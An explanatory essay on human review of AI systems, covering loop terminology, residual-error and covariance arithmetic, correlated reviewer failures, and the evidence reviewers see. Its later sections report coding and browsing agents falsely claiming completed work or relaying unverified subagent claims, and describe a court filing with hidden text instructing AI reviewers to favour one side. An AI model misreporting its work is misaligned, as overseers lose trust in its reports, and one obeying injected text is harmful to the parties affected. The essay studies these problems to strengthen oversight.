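# Human review as a safety check on AI systems: what it assumes and what verifying inputs changes

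## What human review of AI systems is

In human review of an AI system, a person examines the system's output, proposed action or test results and has the power to accept or reject them. Organisations from hospitals to software companies use human review as a safety check, and the law requires it for some systems.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent (a program in which a language model writes and runs commands) to delete some old test records. The agent gets a database address from a configuration file, writes a command to erase one table, and pauses for her approval. She reads the command on her screen and clicks "approve", and the database erases the table.

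*Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for building software around such agents, divides this sort of review into four operations: the software pauses the action, gives the reviewer context, records her decision, and resumes accordingly. A sign-off is a recorded approval by which a named person accepts responsibility for letting something proceed. The developer's click is a sign-off if the record names her and she accepts responsibility for the deletion by clicking, but not if the log shows only that somebody pressed a button.

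### Outputs, actions and releases

The developer was reviewing a proposed action. Other reviewers assess a single output or decide whether to release a whole system. These jobs differ more than the word "review" suggests.

A single output might be a risk score, a diagnosis or a page of text. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that marks suspected bleeding on a head CT scan. A radiologist looks at the mark and the scan, then decides what to do about the patient. The mark harms nobody until someone acts on it, so the radiologist has a chance to check it first. Generated text is harder to review than a score. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that a long document or a piece of code often has no single correct answer to check it against.

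A person reviewing an action has to predict its effects, because a well-formed command can still erase the wrong database table. Agents also act in long sequences, so the reviewer of step forty may need to know what happened at step three.

Release review covers behaviour that hasn't happened yet. The person who approves a new type of aircraft or a new AI model has test results, a description of the design, and an argument that these are enough.

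### Before, during and after

People often use "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely to describe a reviewer. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the two phrases by the person's causal role. A human is in the loop when the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop when the process runs to its end by default, but the person can prevent, change or override the result. They call the in-the-loop human a gate and the on-the-loop human a switch.

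An older scale of automation levels includes both arrangements. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto before acting. Although the levels are only one step apart, a reviewer who doesn't respond blocks the action at level 5 and allows it at level 6. On this account, a mandatory sign-off always puts the person in the loop, however routine it has become. One machine can also combine the arrangements. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene.

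In inspection after the fact, a person reads the logs each day or audits a sample each week. Her findings can change how the system behaves next time, but not the decisions she is reviewing. The classification depends on whether the reviewer can act before a decision takes effect, not on how much time has passed. If an office holds all its automated decisions until a person has reviewed the week's batch, Baum and Laux class that as a slower form of real-time monitoring.

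Some oversight happens before there is anything to review. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine a research leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approves every reply, she is doing the work she delegated, but if she looks only at aggregate patterns, she misses commitments that matter to her, such as keeping unpublished results confidential. So she writes rules and specifies when the agent must stop and ask, lets it run, inspects what happened, and revises the rules. Developers already do something like this. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers set limits for their software agents in advance and draft plans with them, as well as watching them work and correcting the results.

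As a rough rule, reviewing an action afterwards is enough when somebody can restore the earlier state, will notice the error while restoring it still helps, and nobody has suffered from the mistake or relied on it in the meantime. If an agent makes a bad edit to a file under version control (software that keeps every earlier version) and the owner finds it the next morning, she loses a night's work. She cannot undo the disclosure if the agent sends her unpublished results to a journalist. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) makes a similar practical distinction between low-risk navigation, for which logging and a later check may be enough, and high-impact actions, which generally need a preview, a confirmation or explicit approval.

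Designers can make more actions reversible. The same work recommends that agents prefer drafts, dry runs and a recycle bin to permanent changes. If the developer in the example had a tested backup, she could let the agent delete first and check later. Otherwise, she has to catch any mistake at the approval box. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that rollback may be impossible once an agent has taken consequential, irreversible actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks only after acting irreversibly.

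An agent's actions also have to be reversible in combination, so checking whether each step can be undone is not enough. Baum and colleagues stress that an agent can take many small, low-stakes steps whose combined harm becomes visible only at the end.

### The presence of a reviewer and the behaviour of the system

The claim that a person approves every command an agent runs is about process, and anyone can confirm it by looking at how the software works. The presence of a reviewer does not confirm claims about the agent's behaviour, such as that it will not delete customer data more than once in a million commands.

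Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence and argument, that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby, who come from safety-critical computing, ask in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) for good reasons to believe that certain harmful behaviours will not occur, or will occur only very rarely, with "rarely" quantified. The standard way to set out those reasons is an assurance case, or safety case where safety is the subject, which is a step-by-step argument from evidence such as measurements and experiments to a claim about the whole system. An assurance case can include the presence of a reviewer, but this supports the claim about customer data only together with further facts, above all how often the agent proposes a harmful command and how often the reviewer stops one.

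Approval records alone do not supply those facts. Baum and Laux note that a monitor who rightly does nothing makes no difference to that output. Her value is that she would have prevented the output if it had been defective. So a thousand approvals of harmless commands look the same in the log whether she studied each command or clicked without reading. Gaube and colleagues reflect this point in their definition of human oversight, which measures effectiveness by how far oversight lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

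Release sign-off has the same gap between process and behaviour, and aviation shows how wide it can be. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none occurs in the whole operating life of an airliner type. Bloomfield and Rushby translate this into a failure rate of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per hour. If engineers run a system for *n* hours without a failure and know nothing else about it, the odds that it will run another *n* hours without one are only about even. To support a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour, they would need around a billion hours of testing, or about 115,000 years.

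Certifiers address this by studying how the system works and how its makers built it. If that study gives them strong prior confidence that the design contains no faults, *n* hours without failure can support a prediction of about 10*n* more. Bloomfield and Rushby think this understanding is currently infeasible for systems based on machine learning, whose inner workings are opaque. If they are right, a person who approves the release of an AI model has weaker grounds for confidence than a person who approves an aircraft, even if both follow their procedures perfectly.

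This is one reason why so much depends on review while the system runs. Another, according to Mitchell and colleagues, is that agents are too flexible for anyone to list all their possible sequences of actions beforehand, let alone test them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human intervention to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of an action, and relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. That seems sensible for frequent, minor actions, but by the same arithmetic, a clean record would have to be very long to justify relaxing approval much for rare and irreversible ones.

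### Where the phrase comes from

Mitchell and colleagues trace "human in the loop" to three fields, and the person had a different job in each.

In aviation, automation does the routine flying, and the pilot is there to prevent unintended harm by noticing when something is wrong and taking over. In the debate about autonomous weapons, the human authorises a consequential act. Bonnie Docherty's 2012 report for Human Rights Watch sorted weapons by whether a human must initiate the attack, can abort it, or has no part in it, which bears on whether the use of force is lawful. In machine learning, the human mostly helps to train the system. In active learning, for instance, a program picks the examples it is least certain about and a person labels them.

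An approval box can combine all of these. The developer is supposed to catch a mistake, she authorises the deletion, and her click may end up as data for training a later model. Doing one of these jobs well doesn't mean doing the others well. A commander with full authority to order a strike can be wrong about the target, and an annotator can improve next year's model without preventing any harm today. When a company says its product keeps a human in the loop, it's worth asking which of these jobs the human does.

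### The case for a human reviewer

The best argument for review depends on people knowing or noticing something that the system does not. It can hold even if people are no more accurate than machines on average.

Context is the clearest example. The developer may remember that a colleague moved customer accounts onto that database last week, which isn't mentioned in any file the agent has read. She also knows what she meant by "old test records", an ambiguity that more computation would not resolve. Some goals cannot be fully checked by software. Zhu and Cai give the examples of making a document accurate, treating a person fairly and choosing an informative experiment. Software can test parts of these, but Zhu and Cai think the rest needs accountable human judgement.

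People can also recognise a harm that nobody thought to write a rule against, even before they can say why it is wrong, whereas a programmed check covers only the cases its author anticipated. Bloomfield and Rushby credit humans with a wide awareness of their situation, built from analogy, memory and many senses, including smell and vibration. Parts of their contrast with AI, such as those on planning and reasoning, may soon be out of date. The senses also help someone standing next to a machine much more than someone reading a screen.

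Zhu and Cai report on demonstrations, published by the AI company Anthropic, of an interface between AI agents and laboratory equipment. In one case, an agent asked a researcher whether to stop a procedure, and in others an expert had to help diagnose a physical failure. These demonstrations come from a developer, and they show that human knowledge is sometimes decisive but not how often.

Human review also makes someone answerable for the action. If the deletion destroys someone's records, that person can ask the developer why she allowed it and expect reasons. Baum and colleagues argue that whoever sets an agent's terms must answer for what it does even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Someone who approves an individual action has had such an opportunity too, so the argument extends fairly naturally to her. Answerability is valuable in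 itself, but it prevents a wrongful deletion only to the extent that it makes the reviewer check more carefully. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation can make people responsible for harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

### From input to action

All the listed benefits depend on what happens between the configuration file and the database, so it helps to trace the deletion step by step.

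It begins with the inputs, which are the data, measurements, documents and instructions that a system acts on. In this example, the inputs are the developer's request and the file with the database address. The check as a whole assumes that the file is accurate and up to date, and that whoever wrote it was entitled to do so.

The agent then turns the request and the address into a command. The assumption here is that the command either does what the developer asked or leaves some trace of the mistake that a person could find.

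The software then shows the command in an approval box, perhaps with a line of explanation that the agent generated. For review to work, whatever would make the deletion harmful has to be visible in the box, or at least close enough that the developer will look for it.

The reviewer then judges the request. This step assumes that she is still paying attention on the fiftieth request of the day, knows enough about databases to recognise a bad command, forms her own view instead of adopting the agent's, and has time to do so. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes four requirements for an effective overseer from earlier work. Three of them apply at or just before this step: access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and fitting intentions, which roughly means wanting to do the job for the right reasons.

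The remaining requirement is causal power, which applies at the last step, when the click takes effect. Clicking "reject" must actually stop the deletion, and the developer must be free to click it. The command that runs must also be the one she read, and the database must not have changed in any important way since she read it. The database can change even when everyone is careful, because other work may continue while an approval is pending. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) therefore recommends that once a person has decided, the software should re-check any actions that depended on the decision against current data before running them.

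## How to calculate what a review step removes

The developer who reads a deletion command can mistakenly approve one that destroys customer accounts or reject one that would have done what she wanted. The detection rate is the share of harmful errors that a reviewer stops, and the miss rate is the share the reviewer misses, so a reviewer who stops 90% of harmful errors has a miss rate of 10%. A false alarm is a correct output or harmless action that the reviewer rejects. The harmful errors that remain after review are the residual error.

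The obvious way to estimate residual error is to multiply two rates:

residual error = system error rate × reviewer miss rate

If an agent gets one command in 100 wrong and the reviewer misses one error in ten, then one command in 1,000 is both wrong and approved. Bloomfield and Rushby call an engineering version of this argument simplistic. In that version, two systems that each fail at most once in 10,000 demands would together fail at most once in 100 million. They object that this result depends on the two systems failing independently, and that nobody has a feasible way to validate that they do.

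For human review, the multiplication is always correct if the miss rate is the share of this system's actual errors that this reviewer lets through. That share is hard to find out because nobody has a list of the errors that got through. An organisation is more likely to have an average from elsewhere, such as a test of the reviewer on a typical mix of cases. Multiplying by that average gives the right answer only if the system and the reviewer fail independently, meaning the reviewer is no worse at spotting errors on the cases the system gets wrong than on any others.

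### Easy cases and hard cases

Suppose an AI system processes 100,000 insurance claims and a person reviews every result. Most claims are easy for both the system and the reviewer, and a minority are hard for both.

| | Easy claims | Hard claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| System error rate | 0.1% | 5% | 0.59% |
| Reviewer miss rate | 5% | 60% | 10.5% |
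| System errors | 90 | 500 | 590 |
| Errors that pass review | 4.5 | 300 | 304.5 |

The 10.5% is the reviewer's average miss rate over all claims. She misses 5% of errors on nine-tenths of claims and 60% on the remaining tenth. If the insurer multiplies the 590 errors by 10.5%, it expects about 62 to pass review, but about 305 do, nearly five times as many. The reviewer catches about 48% of the system's actual errors, not the 89.5% implied by her average.

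On nine claims out of ten, the reviewer would catch 95% of errors. But the system makes hardly any errors on those claims, so she can remove only a few there. About 85% of its errors are on the hard claims, where she misses more than she catches.

### The general formula

Real cases don't fall into two neat classes, so the general version gives each case its own pair of probabilities. Let a(x) be the probability that the system gets case x wrong, and let m(x) be the probability that the reviewer lets a wrong output on case x through. The probability of both is a(x) × m(x). To get the residual error, average that product over all cases, giving common cases more weight than rare ones. Writing E for this average:

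E[a(x)m(x)] = E[a]E[m] + Cov(a,m)

The first term on the right is the simple formula. The second is the covariance, which measures how much the two probabilities rise and fall together. It is the average, over all cases, of the amount by which a(x) exceeds its average times the amount by which m(x) exceeds its average.

For a hard claim in the example, the system's error probability is 0.0441 above its average and the reviewer's miss probability is 0.495 above hers, so the product is about 0.0218. For an easy claim, both are below average, so the product is still positive, at about 0.0003. Weighting the products by 10% and 90% gives a covariance of about 0.0024, or 243 claims in 100,000. Adding the 62 from the simple formula gives a total of 305.

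This extra term measures correlated failure, the tendency of two checks to fail on the same cases. It is zero if the reviewer is equally likely to catch an error in every case, or if the system is equally likely to err in every case. It is negative if the reviewer is better at catching errors in the cases where the system is more likely to make them. Review then removes more errors than the simple formula gives.

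### From redundant software to mammograms

The formula comes from software engineering, where several teams would write the same program separately and a computer would run all the versions and take a majority vote. The vote was meant to keep one team's mistake from affecting the result. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that writing the versions separately does not by itself make their failures independent.

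Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. If two programs are chosen at random, the probability that both fail on a random input is E[θ²], which equals (E[θ])² plus the variance of θ. This is the covariance formula for two checks with the same strengths and weaknesses. Since variance is never negative, the programs fail together more often than independence predicts, unless every input is equally difficult.

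Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one set of conditions each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails, and under another a 0.6 chance. Somebody picks the conditions at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time, so two tails would have probability 0.25 if the tosses were independent. The actual probability is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26. The coins don't affect each other, but if one lands tails, the conditions are more likely to be the ones that favour tails, so the other coin is more likely to have landed tails too.

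The gap between the actual rate of joint failure and the rate expected under independence is small for coins but can be huge for rare failures. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs, one of which is trivial and makes up 99% of the traffic. A program fails 0.58% of the time on average. If failures were independent, a pair of programs would fail together about 34 times in a million, but they fail together about 3,700 times in a million. A low average failure rate is therefore no reason to expect independence, because the gap depends on how unevenly failures are spread across inputs.

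Littlewood and colleagues recount an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Yet groups of three that decided by majority were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions. Correlated checks can still be well worth having, but multiplying their failure rates as if they were independent overstates their benefit.

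In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all the programmers draw on the same stock of methods. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) let the versions come from different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative, meaning that two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Human review relies on a similar hope, since a person and a machine learning system work so differently. But Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application, because general differences between the two don't show that they differ on the cases that matter.

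Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, extended the approach to people working with computers. They studied breast cancer screening, in which a tool marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. Unlike the insurer's system, this tool assists the reader instead of proposing a decision for her to check, but the same arithmetic applies.

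The paper's example uses illustrative numbers and includes only patients who have cancer, so every failure is a missed cancer. On easy cases, the reader misses 14% of cancers when the tool has marked them correctly and 18% when it hasn't. On difficult cases, the figures are 40% and 90%. With nine easy cases for every difficult one, the reader and tool together miss 18.9% of cancers.

Suppose the designers can cut the tool's failures by a factor of ten on one kind of case. Improving the tool on the difficult cases lowers the overall miss rate to 17.1%, compared with 18.7% for the easy cases, although there are many more easy cases. Even a tool that never failed would leave a miss rate of 16.6%, because the reader sometimes dismisses a cancer that the tool has marked.

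If the insurer's developers eliminated every error on easy claims, the system would make 500 errors instead of 590, but the number that pass review would fall only from about 305 to 300.

### Why a system and its reviewer fail on the same cases

Some cases are difficult for everyone. A person and a machine can both misread a blurred scan or an oddly worded claim, even if neither influences the other. Bloomfield and Rushby expect some driving situations to be hard for any perception system to interpret. They mention a pedestrian thrown under the wheels of a self-driving taxi, and doubt that any test set would have included such an event. They also warn that difficult cases don't seem to become rarer as engineers examine more of them, so engineers can't expect to find them all.

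Shared information causes a different kind of correlation, which can arise even on cases that look easy. Suppose the configuration file from the earlier example mistakenly gives the address of the live customer database. The agent writes an otherwise correct command for the wrong database. The developer checks the address in the command against the file, and it matches. Her miss probability on this case is close to 1, and reading more carefully won't lower it.

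Bloomfield and Rushby find the same flaw in some self-driving car designs in which a second system checks whether the main system's actions are safe. If the checker relies on the main system's picture of the road, it will also miss any pedestrian the main system missed. They suggest giving the checker its own sensors, or at least different software for interpreting the sensor data. The equivalent for a human reviewer is a source of information that doesn't come through the system she is checking.

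The third cause is the system's influence on the reviewer. Strigini and colleagues first modelled the reader and the tool as looking for features separately, so that on any given X-ray one's failure has no effect on the other's. They doubted that this holds in practice, because a reader who sees the tool's marks may look less hard at the unmarked areas, even if she has been instructed not to. Their second model therefore lets the reader's chance of failure depend on whether the tool succeeded. Similarly, m(x) has to be the reviewer's probability of missing the error when she can see the system's wrong answer. A figure measured when she worked alone may be too low, or occasionally too high.

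This influence can have causes other than laziness. *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues) describes an operator who fails to react to a danger because the computer raised no alarm. It argues against calling this "over-reliance", because the label can misidentify the causes and lead to training that doesn't address some of them. The influence can also be hard to see in the results, because an average can hide the harm if the aid helps on some cases and hinders on others. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalyses a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms, and warns that common methods of assessment may miss the ways in which a computer aid makes decisions worse.

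A reviewer and a system can miss the same cases because those cases are hard for both, even if the system doesn't influence the reviewer. In the screening example, the reader misses 90% of difficult cancers when the tool fails and 40% when it succeeds. The tool may be swaying her, but Strigini and colleagues point out that the "difficult" class may itself contain a mixture of cases. If both reader and tool tend to succeed on the milder cases and fail on the worst ones, the same gap would appear even if she ignored the tool completely. Hiding the system's answer until the reviewer has formed her own view could reduce influence, but it wouldn't make a blurred scan easier to read.

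### The cost in false alarms

So far the count includes only wrong outputs, but the insurer's reviewer will also reject some correct ones. Suppose her false-alarm rate is 2%. The system gets 99,410 claims right, so she wrongly rejects about 1,988 of them. She also stops about 285 real errors, which make up only about 13% of her roughly 2,270 rejections.

Correct outputs outnumber errors by about 168 to 1, so even with a 2% false-alarm rate, the reviewer raises more false alarms than she catches errors. This imbalance grows as the system improves. If the developers made the system ten times as accurate on both kinds of claim and the reviewer didn't change, only about 1.4% of her rejections would be right. Her colleagues would have good reason to find her objections tiresome, even though some would still matter a great deal.

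A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejects everything detects every error. Strigini and colleagues note that in tasks like reading X-rays, a person or a program can often miss far fewer cancers by accepting more false alarms, until there are so many that the exercise becomes useless. How many to accept depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed error. Sending a correct claim back for another look might take ten minutes, while recalling a healthy woman for cancer tests is a much greater burden on her.

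### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose the insurer adds a second reviewer because the first misses too many errors. She has the same skills and sees the same evidence, and either reviewer can reject a claim. Using the 10.5% average, the insurer would expect her to cut the 305 remaining errors to about 32.

But almost all the errors that reach the second reviewer are on hard claims, because the first has already caught most of the easy ones. She misses 60% of the errors on hard claims, so about 180 errors get past both reviewers. A third reviewer would leave about 108. If the second reviewer's false alarms fall on different claims from the first's, the pair wrongly reject about 3,940 correct outputs instead of 1,988. In that case, adding the second reviewer stops 124 more errors and causes about 1,950 more false alarms for the insurer.

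Even the figure of 180 is optimistic, because it assumes that each reviewer independently has a 60% chance of missing the error on each hard claim, as if misses came from lapses of attention. Perhaps 60% of the errors on hard claims instead leave no trace in the file, and any competent reviewer catches the rest. The first reviewer's results would be the same in both cases, but in the second case about 300 errors would remain however many people reviewed the claims.

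Similarly, Strigini and colleagues distinguish two benefits of a second check. Repeating a task helps with random errors because the same lapse is unlikely to happen twice, and diversity helps with systematic errors because different checkers have different weak points. A second reviewer with the same training and evidence mostly helps with random errors.

Eckhardt and Lee found similar diminishing returns for software. In one of their hypothetical populations of programs, it took seventeen versions to reach a failure probability below one in a billion, whereas five would have been enough if the versions had failed independently. In another, no number of versions could bring the failure probability below five in a million, because on a few inputs at least half of the programs were wrong and the correct ones couldn't win the vote. These results are for majority voting. If each reviewer can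 veto, only one needs to see the error, so only errors that every reviewer would miss set a lower limit on the failure probability.

A second reviewer who is worse on average can be the better choice. A reviewer who misses 20% of errors on every claim, easy or hard, has nearly twice the first reviewer's average miss rate of 10.5%. As the second reviewer, she would leave only about 61 errors, while a second reviewer identical to the first would leave 180. Even working alone, she would leave 118, compared with the first reviewer's 305. Strigini and colleagues similarly say that a detection tool that was especially good at the cancers readers find hardest could be very useful, even if it were much less good at most others.

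Littlewood and colleagues warn, however, that a second check can be very different from the first and still so unreliable that a copy of the first would have been better. The insurer also needs some reason to expect the new person to do better on hard claims, and different evidence is a good one. For the developer's deletion, a colleague who administers the database and can inspect its contents is probably a better check than three people reading the same approval box.

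### What the formula takes for granted

The covariance formula is exact only for the probabilities that go into it, and its result changes with the mix of cases. If the proportion of hard claims doubled to 20%, perhaps because the insurer entered a new market, the system would make 1,080 errors and about 604 would pass review, even though the system and the reviewer would be no more likely to err on any given claim. Strigini and colleagues raise this problem for clinical trials, which include a much higher proportion of cancers than the screened population, where it is under 1%. Researchers can reweight the results for a different mix, but only if they have sorted the cases into classes that capture what makes them difficult.

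Reweighting also assumes that the reviewer behaves the same way in the new conditions, which may be false. Readers who rarely see a cancer may look for it differently from readers who know that the trial contains many. Readers might also become less attentive if they thought the tool had improved, though Strigini and colleagues point out that the tool's misses are so rare in real screening that readers may never notice a change. Reviewers can also tire over a long run of approvals, and then m depends on the time of day as well as on the case.

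The insurer can't calculate the covariance from its ordinary records. After a year, its log would contain about 2,270 rejections, which somebody could sort into real errors and false alarms. But the 305 errors that passed would look like any other approved claims until a customer complained. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers must measure the dependence between two checks and cannot assume it. Bloomfield and Rushby think that people can establish modest confidence in independence and detect signs of its absence, but can't validate it to the standard that very low failure rates require. The useful measurement is the reviewer's miss rate on errors like the system's own. If the insurer tested her with planted errors spread evenly over all claims, it would get 10.5%, which isn't her miss rate on the system's errors.

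An average over reviewers can also mislead. In the Knight and Leveson experiment, groups of three versions were much more reliable than single versions on average, but some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions. If an organisation has one reviewer on the night shift, the miss rate for that shift is that person's, which may differ from the department's average.

The formula also counts every error equally. If a mistake on a hard claim does ten times as much harm as one on an easy claim, review still stops 48% of the errors but prevents only about 41% of the harm, because the worst errors are the most likely to get through. Multiplying each case's a(x)m(x) by the harm an error on it would do, before taking the average, accounts for this.

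The calculation also leaves out what happens after a rejection. It assumes the reviewer can only stop an output, which *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) calls "trivial monitoring". Many reviewers instead replace the output with their own answer. If the insurer's reviewer did that and got 10% of her replacements wrong, she would introduce about 199 new errors from her 1,988 false alarms alone, cancelling most of the benefit of the 285 errors she caught.

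Finally, someone has to decide what counts as an error. If the insurer's written rules require both the system and the reviewer to deny a kind of claim that the policy covers, those denials are correct by the rules. The wrongly refused customers appear in neither the system's error rate nor the reviewer's miss rate. The calculated residual error is therefore too low, even if the insurer measured everything else carefully.

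## What the reviewer is shown

The developer could draw on four kinds of evidence about the deletion. The output is the command itself. The summary is the agent's one-line explanation beside it, such as "removes old test records". The log lists the steps the agent took, such as opening the configuration file and choosing a table. She could also check the table or the project notes that define a test record, without relying on the agent.

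### The output

A reviewer can spot errors in an output when they conflict with something the reviewer already knows. The developer will probably notice if the command names the customers table, for example, but omissions are much harder to see.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, a description of each action and regular screenshots. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants gave the agent three errands at once, including saving every tuna appetiser on a recipe site to a file. Five of the ten completed attempts at that errand were wrong, usually because the agent hadn't scrolled through the appetiser section. An incomplete file of tuna recipes looks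 much like a complete one.

Computer code has the advantage that a reviewer can run it, but she has to run the right test. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective with no outward sign. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks, failed to produce evidence that would have exposed the defect, or had that evidence and misread it.

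People also judge outputs by features that have little to do with accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was right.

### The agent's summary

A summary is quicker to check than the work it describes, and it sometimes shows the reviewer where to look, as when an agent writes that it couldn't find a price and guessed. But whatever caused an error in the work can also cause it in the summary. Suppose a developer asks an agent to remove old test records, and the agent takes that phrase to mean every record more than a year old. It will write a command that deletes them all and may well describe the command as "removes old test records". Because the summary repeats the wording of the request, the developer can't find the misunderstanding by comparing the two.

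*AgentSWE* (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with records of what the agents had done and delivered. The records contradicted nine reports in which the agent claimed to have completed the work, but none of the 21 in which it admitted failure or partial completion. The sample is small, but it suggests that a reviewer should give more weight to an agent's admission of failure than to its claim of success.

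Other work gives some idea of how common false reports are among the problems users have with agents. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted failures that users had described and found 679, or 10.3%, in which an agent misreported its own actions. One user discovered that one of 15 files lacked a working update, although the agent had reported otherwise. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the episodes where the agent's behaviour departed from what the developer wanted. Because both figures are shares of known problems, they don't give the chance that a particular summary is false, and they leave out false reports that nobody discovered.

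An agent's report can be false without the agent lying. *MCAIR* (2026) proposes a way to detect false claims of completion, which it treats as mismatches between the report and the recorded actions, without inferring an intent to deceive. An agent may also repeat an error from another source. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity*, Anthropic acknowledges that its model Claude Opus 5 can relay claims from subagents (other agents working under it) without verifying them.

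Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, sensibly proposes that an agent's own report is enough to mark work as ready for checking, but that marking it as complete requires independently observed evidence.

### The log

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) separates the plan and the report, which the agent wrote, from the log of the tool calls it executed. If the surrounding software records those calls, a reviewer can see from the log that an agent took its figures from the wrong website or never ran the tests it mentioned.

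The log that a product displays often mixes recorded actions with the agent's descriptions of them. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study asked Magentic-UI to order a pizza, then added garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. That log entry was a summary of one step, and it could be wrong in the same way as any other summary.

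Even an accurate record of a call doesn't show that the call had the intended effect. For example, a database returns a success message even when the call deleted the wrong table.

A log also tends to leave out choices that took no action, such as leaving a box unticked. In another errand, participants asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, because claiming the residents' price meant ticking a box. Only two people noticed this, one because they happened to be watching at the time.

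### The sources and the resulting state

The most direct way to check whether the fries are in the cart is to look in the cart. Inspecting the result, or the documents the agent worked from, can expose false statements in the output, the summary and the log. It would also have exposed the failed update among the 15 files if the user had checked that file.

This evidence also has gaps. A correct result doesn't show that the agent used a sound method, so the same method may fail tomorrow. A reviewer may check the table that the agent meant to change and never learn that it also changed another. Someone approving an action in advance has no result to inspect. For a deletion, the developer could come close by querying the database for the rows that the command would delete, but few actions are so easy to preview.

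The reviewer may also have too many sources to read. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that when a model draws on thousands of data points, a person couldn't realistically sift through them to tell whether its output is wrong. Sampling helps if errors are common, but it can easily miss a single false entry that the result depends on.

Even a reviewer who opens the right document may not see what the system read. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, describes a Connecticut case, *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, in which a litigant put text in his filings that software could read but people couldn't see. The text told any AI system reviewing the filing to favour his side. The attempt failed because, according to Hopkins in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, the court wasn't using AI to decide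 the matter. But if a clerk had checked an AI-written summary against the filing on her screen, she would have been reading a different text from the one the AI received.

### The case for better explanations and logs

An obvious remedy is to show reviewers more of what the agent did and organise it better. Reviewers who see only the result can't catch errors that exist only in the process. A raw log may contain the evidence, but few people will read several hundred entries to find it. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study complained that the displayed log was repetitive and hard to return to after a break. A display that highlighted the important steps could save reviewers time and help them catch more errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, so even a modest gain would be worth having.

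Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this idea in their second study by condensing the log in three ways. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A "citation" design gave a short written justification with links to screenshots. A "specification" design listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged finished answers, two wrong and one right for each design.

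Reviewers identified 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Each design came with different questions, which may explain some of the gap. The specification also took longest, at nearly nine minutes per answer compared with about six and a half for the others.

The participants' reasons for accepting wrong answers help explain the flowchart's poor result. They often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, or that they would have done something similar. But a flowchart mostly shows the agent's plan, and an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page. Some participants also accepted an answer because it came with supporting evidence, sometimes without opening all of the screenshots.

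For the third study, the researchers built a new interface that kept the full log and added the requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant text or screenshot. A requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the original interface for four and the new one for the other four, and could browse the web freely with both.

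When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took about 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. With so few people, the confidence interval for this difference includes zero. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the old, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

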